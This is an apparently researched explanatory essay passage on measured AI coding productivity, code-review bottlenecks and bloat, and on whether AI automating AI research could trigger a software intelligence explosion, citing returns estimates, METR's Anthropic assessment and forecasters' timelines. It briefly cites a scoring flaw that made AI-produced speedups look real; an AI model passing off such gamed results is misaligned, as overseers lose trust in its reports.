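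People report much larger gains in surveys. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI but thought their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave lower estimates of value than any other group it examined. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial measured a slowdown.

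### More code, a little more software

Two large field studies followed companies and individuals instead of single tasks. Economists at MIT and the Wharton School tracked 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at recent adopters with changes at other companies over the same months.

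In the table, a pull request is a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the program. The figures for Chen and Stratton's study come from Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

| Measure | Autocomplete, 100,000 developers | Agents, 100,000 developers | Agents, 718 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +30% |
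| Pull requests | | +65% | +23% |
| Finished output | +10% releases | +20% releases | No significant change in issues resolved |

The two studies' results for lines of code differ enormously, probably partly because one follows individuals who adopted the tools and the other follows whole companies, where many employees may use them little. In both, the effect shrinks at each step towards a finished product, so an analyst who looked only at lines of code would wrongly conclude that agents had made programmers eight times as productive.

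Chen and Stratton traced the loss to code review. After companies adopted agents, pull requests took 49% longer to get from submission to acceptance. The share that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. 14% more of the companies' workers reviewed code. AI could eventually take over more of this work. Although 80% of the companies used some form of AI review by March 2026, AI wrote only 23% of review comments.

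The MIT and Wharton economists summarized the bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work on review, integration and release. Their estimate was 0.25. Brooks's formula is mathematically equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, so they found a tighter bottleneck than his arithmetic implies. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula becomes

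total gain = ((1 − f) + f/s³)^(−1/3)

If writing code and the human work after it count equally (f = 0.5), unlimited code doubles output under Brooks's formula but raises it by only 26% under this one. One reason may be that, under Brooks's formula, programmers can spend all the time they save on the remaining work. In practice, the people who write more code are not always the ones who review it, and the extra code adds to the reviewers' work.

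An elasticity estimated from today's companies may not last. If agents learn to review and release code dependably, the share of the work that only people can do will shrink. Companies may also reorganize, as they did when earlier technologies changed which step was slowest. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a company may put more into each one, but Chen and Stratton looked for a change in the size or complexity of the issues that companies resolved and found none.

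New apps began to appear faster in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store after the middle of 2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four stores that the MIT and Wharton economists examined. Most of the additional apps had almost no users. Some were probably poor, and customers may not have found others. These figures leave out the benefit of small programs that people can now have made for a single purpose and never publish. An office like the one Brooks described in the 1980s, which had to adapt its payroll to a package, may now be able to afford a custom program again.

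### What agents finish without help

The trials and field studies mostly measure people working with AI, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

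Success fell less with task length than it would under Ord's constant failure rate, where doubling a task's length would cut a 46% success rate to 21%. But researchers probably delegated the long tasks they expected to go well. They may also have changed what they delegated between March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that, for this reason, the figures do not isolate improvements in the models.

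Agents' success depended more on the type of task than on its length. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. For a team that did both, Brooks's formula would give very different gains depending on how the team divided its time.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would sacrifice to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If they were right, a team of six with agents can do as much as a team of ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. This estimate is within the range of METR's survey and just as subjective. The median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Developer productivity counts only human labour, so it can rise even when the total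 cost of a project does not fall.

Agents have advanced fastest where a computer can check their work. By October 2026, as 404 Media and TechSpot reported, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of old video games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. A player's copy of a game contains only machine instructions, so an agent recovers the source one small routine at a time. It writes a possible version of the routine, compiles it with the kind of compiler the original developers used, and compares the result with the original instructions. It then uses any differences to revise its version until the two match exactly.

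This suits agents because the check takes seconds and needs no human reader, so failed attempts use only computing time. A game also contains thousands of routines, which many agents can work on at once. Developers of AI models can also use automatic checks like this in training, rewarding a model when its program passes, so models get much more practice at such tasks.

The original game is also a complete specification. Its designers decided long ago what happens when a character walks into a wall, including the mistakes that players now expect. In Brooks's terms, they dealt with most of the essential difficulty, and agents have to reconstruct code that expresses their design. A new game has no original to compare it with. Successful reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about how well agents can design software, though it is strong evidence that expressing a settled design no longer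 needs much human labour.

Automatic checking doesn't explain everything, however. Agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves a model, even though deciding whether a run has gone wrong often takes judgement, while the speed and output of serving code can be measured. This is possibly because a monitor only has to notice and report a problem, but new serving code has to work with a large system that many other people are changing.

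### Whether cheap code creates more bloat

Wirth blamed bloat on programmers who lacked the time to simplify their first design. AI could help by saving time, but it also makes a clumsy first design much easier to extend. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters added far more code at first, but that gain disappeared after about two months. Automatic warnings about possible defects rose by about 30% and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 40%, and both increases lasted. The researchers found that these increases later slowed development.

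Agents seem particularly weak at extending code repeatedly. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents build on their own earlier programs as the requirements changed, and measured how verbose the code became and how far its structure deteriorated. Problems accumulated from one round to the next. Benchmarks that set a fresh task each time would miss this, because code can pass its tests and still be hard to change later.

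Evidence on duplication is weaker. GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code, reported that copied lines grew from about 8% of changed lines in 2021 to 12% in 2024, while the share that programmers moved to reorganize a program fell sharply. The timing fits the spread of AI assistants, but GitClear could not tell which lines AI had written, and it benefits if customers worry about the quality of their code.

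The extra work often falls on a few experienced people. Feiyang Xu and colleagues at Tilburg University found that after Copilot arrived, the core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Less experienced contributors had become more productive, but someone had to check and repair their code. The increase in review comments that Chen and Stratton found could have a similar cause, although reviewers may also be more suspicious of code they think AI wrote.

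All of these researchers measured the code and the work it caused, not the memory or processor time of the finished programs. A duplicated routine makes a program harder to maintain but may not slow it down. AI can also reduce bloat, since an agent can write the one function a developer needs instead of importing a package with hundreds. Agents can also speed up existing code if they have a reliable test. In the earlier example, two weeks of a programmer's time saved each user a second per working day. If an agent cut the programmer's work to one day, including the review, it would pay for itself just as quickly with a tenth as many users. But companies would still need a reason to do it, and most customers choose programs for qualities other than efficiency.

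AI also creates a new kind of waste when a program uses a language model for routine work. Someone with a thousand addresses to reformat can ask a model to write a short program, which then reformats them in a fraction of a second. They can instead have the model rewrite each address itself, which takes billions of operations per word and occasionally introduces an error. Both requests take about a minute to type, and a user who can't program may see no reason to ask for the program.

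## What software progress implies for an intelligence explosion

AI companies use coding agents to develop their next models, and better models make better agents. Forecasters in 2001 gave this loop less weight. Kurzweil extrapolated computing power and allowed about ten years for the software to follow. Forecasters now often ask what would happen if hardware stopped improving. A software-driven intelligence explosion would occur if AI could improve AI software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI able to automate AI research could start such a runaway loop.

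Recent AI progress would have been much slower with hardware held fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies yearly gains of about 4.5 from training computation, 3 from training algorithms and 3 from improvements made after pretraining, for a total of more than 30. Without growth in computation, the yearly gain would be a factor of 9. Even that is probably too high, because some algorithmic gains grow with scale.

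### Why returns of one are the threshold

Returns to software research measure how many times AI efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, such as removing duplicated web pages from the training text, so each further gain takes more work. If returns are exactly one, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes the same amount of time and efficiency grows at a steady rate. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if returns are above one, and more time if they are below one.

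In the simplest case, where researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, where r is the returns. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes nearly five years when r is 0.8, eight months when r is 1.07, and 16 days when r is 2. Returns of 1.07 would count as an explosion, but the first ten doublings would take more than eight years.

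Researchers estimate returns by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, collects the published figures and adds a new one. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both vision and language models.

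| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
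| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below one. Chess programs improved for decades, yet the central estimate for chess is still too low for the process to have sustained itself. All the estimates come from periods when computers were also improving, so some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on more computation. Ho and Whitfill state their view in the title *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

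### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The usual calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

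If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work at almost no cost, but people still have to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can then grow by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, a company whose AI can do half the tasks could get at most 5.9 times as much research. If σ were zero, it could get only twice as much, by moving all its people to the tasks AI can't do. This doubling matches Brooks's arithmetic for removing half of a programmer's work.

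If only capability improves, AI can attempt more tasks, but the company has to run them all on the same chips. It has no more AI researchers than before, and fewer for each task.

Tadepalli derives a measure of returns for each condition. For efficiency, it is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The rates are in natural logarithms, so they correspond to growth by factors of about 2.5 and 2.4 a year. The 0.92 is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of better hardware, and the other half is split among three estimates of training efficiency. The 0.86 is the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. At these rates, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next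 doubling.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon, which had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. The 0.46 is the share of that growth due to software rather than to more training computation. The 1.31 measures how quickly the amount of research work falls as tasks get longer, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. The 0.39 is 1 − σ.

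With the other inputs unchanged, capability returns would stay above one even if the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI ability, took almost 15 months to double, or if σ were zero. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which raises the growth rate to 2.31 and capability returns to about 4.1. Efficiency returns, which were the ones in doubt, stay at 1.07 because the time horizon does not enter their calculation.

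The 1.31 is probably the weakest input to capability returns. It comes from only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects that last months are far longer than any of these tasks. When Tadepalli included tasks longer than one hour, the figure fell to 0.52, which means each doubling would automate only 30% of the remaining work. Fithian also found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, so some past growth in horizons may overstate the growth in ability.

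### How much depends on the efficiency rate

Tadepalli drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times to account for their uncertainty. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

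The draws are more useful for identifying which inputs matter. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounted for 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurred, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The next table shows why. It divides several of the efficiency rates given earlier by the same growth in research input, 0.86.

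| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Training, counting only gains that do not depend on scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.09× | 0.10 |
| Training a small model to a fixed loss (Gundlach) | 1.6× | 0.55 |
| Training language models to a fixed loss (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Running open-weight models at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2× | 1.36 |
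| All stages of training, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10× | 2.7 |

The two lowest rates come closest to describing fixed hardware, because companies without new chips could not benefit from gains that appear only at larger scale. They are still not a fair test, because both describe training, while the number of AIs that can do research depends on the cost of running them. Both rates also cover years before the recent surge in hiring. The 3.2-fold rate does describe the cost of running a model, but some of the cheap models it covers learned from larger ones that took a great deal of computation to train. For a world without new chips, 1.07 is probably too high if efficiency continues to grow at the pace of the years these studies cover.

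AI software progress may not have sped up, even though OpenAI's models have recently improved faster at predicting code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Better methods could explain this, but so could larger training runs or training data that more closely resemble OpenAI's code. Until researchers know how much computation each model took to train, they can't convert the fall into an efficiency rate.

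How to measure research input, the other half of the fraction, is also open to dispute. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. If staff growth is the right measure, efficiency returns are about 4.4. If the measure should also include the computation spent on experiments, research input grows at a rate of about 1.15 and returns fall to 0.8.

### Where bloat, errors and development effort come in

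These calculations account for bloat, reliability and ease of development only indirectly. Bloat lowers efficiency by reducing the research that agents produce per chip. Errors lower capability by limiting the tasks that a company can hand over to AI. The labour of building and maintaining software is part of the work that people still do.

There is a good argument that software waste matters little here, because returns depend on rates of growth and a constant level of waste cancels out. If a company wastes half its computation this year and half next year, its growth is the same as if it had wasted none. Removing waste helps only once. A training program that reaches 40% of its chips' peak speed can become at most 2.5 times faster, which equals about one year of efficiency growth at Tadepalli's rate. Large AI models also spend most of their computation on a small number of routines that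 specialists have already tuned, so bloat in ordinary software such as word processors doesn't affect them.

The same reasoning applies to reliability if it improves at a steady rate. Naam estimated that the horizon for OpenAI's own work was 33 times shorter than METR's results would suggest. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the one for real work would lag by about a year and a half, and capability returns would not change. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data on tasks that researchers chose for themselves can't establish a trend, but if the gap did keep widening, capability returns would be lower.

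Those who argue the opposite point out that research involves much more than training runs. Researchers also need software they can trust to prepare data, run experiments and score the results. A flaw in a scoring program can make a worthless method look like a breakthrough, as happened with Sakana AI's false speedups. If agents then spend weeks building on the mistake, a faster model only produces more wasted work.

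Unautomated tasks could also hold up the rest of the research. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, which contradicts Tadepalli's assumption that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. According to Newsroom America, METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and choosing a research direction may need similar judgement. If time horizons double on tasks that a computer can check while judgement improves slowly, they overstate how much research AI can take over.

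The argument from growth rates seems right about bloat, which could delay an explosion but hardly prevent one. It is less convincing about reliability and development effort. As AI speeds up the tasks it does well, the tasks it does badly take up a growing share of the time, so the reduction in research output is not a constant factor.

### Experiments and the limits of efficiency

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli names this as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks but leaves it out of the analysis. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how well research labour can replace research computation, and got opposite answers depending on which computation they counted. When they counted all research computation, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing their experiments better.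 When they counted only experiments near the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Eth and Davidson discuss two such obstacles, experiments that need a lot of computation and training runs that take months, and conclude that there may be ways around both. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for experiments as well as for finished models. After two doublings of efficiency, a four-month training run would take one month on the same chips.

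This works only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so researchers who could run only small tests would have undervalued the most important design of the past decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. AI research is a branch of computer science, but a full-scale test can cost more than a clinical trial.

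Even with returns above one, an explosion would end when software approached the best possible efficiency, a limit that Tadepalli's equations do not include. People who think this limit is far away often point to the brain. Joseph Carlsmith judged in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform the brain's tasks. That is about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years, while the largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶. On these figures, people learn with about 500 times less computation, which leaves room for at least nine more doublings of efficiency.

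The comparison is loose because Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, evolution did some of the brain's learning in advance, and nobody has memorized as much as a language model. But there is no reason to think evolution produced the most efficient way to learn. The 2026 proof about matrix multiplication sets no useful limit on further efficiency gains, because developers have mostly gained efficiency by doing fewer multiplications rather than faster ones.

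### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

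Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold acceleration in AI progress implies a far larger speedup in research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training computation and better software had contributed equally to progress, and computation kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally for improving software, and the chips for experiments are limited, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour has to speed up about 10 times.

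Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. Their agreement with the calculation is limited evidence, because each step of the calculation is rough and programmers in METR's own trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

A doubled pace also does not show that returns are above one. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, whereas an explosion requires acceleration without new hardware. Handing work to AI could abruptly speed up progress even with returns below one, but progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce grows no faster than before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR as having seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns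 that would prevent further acceleration. That is encouraging for those who expect an explosion, but a year is a short time to notice diminishing returns.

### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which changed their method more than their dates. They had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now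 preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) substantially changed their dates in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

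They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is how they read METR's report. Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its employees reported, so they are not independent.

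Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% to such a large acceleration by November. A result that surprising should make a forecaster doubt the model, and they did look for its faults, but it should also raise some doubt about the measurement, especially when the main evidence is secret. They published quickly and said there might be errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

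Their forecast also depends on superhuman research taste. Tadepalli counts better-than-human judgement only as a gain in efficiency on tasks that AI can already do, and acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by such taste. If superhuman taste lets researchers make more progress with the same chips, experiments would be less of an obstacle. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful suggests that public models don't have such taste yet.

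Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organizations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. This view is compatible with a forecast about research inside AI companies, because a company could automate its own research in 2027 and still wait for hospitals, courts and regulators to adapt to the results.

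Kapoor and his co-authors do disagree with the AI Futures Project about the research itself. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they think most tests of whether AI can improve itself measure only the checkable kind. In their own test, leading agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.
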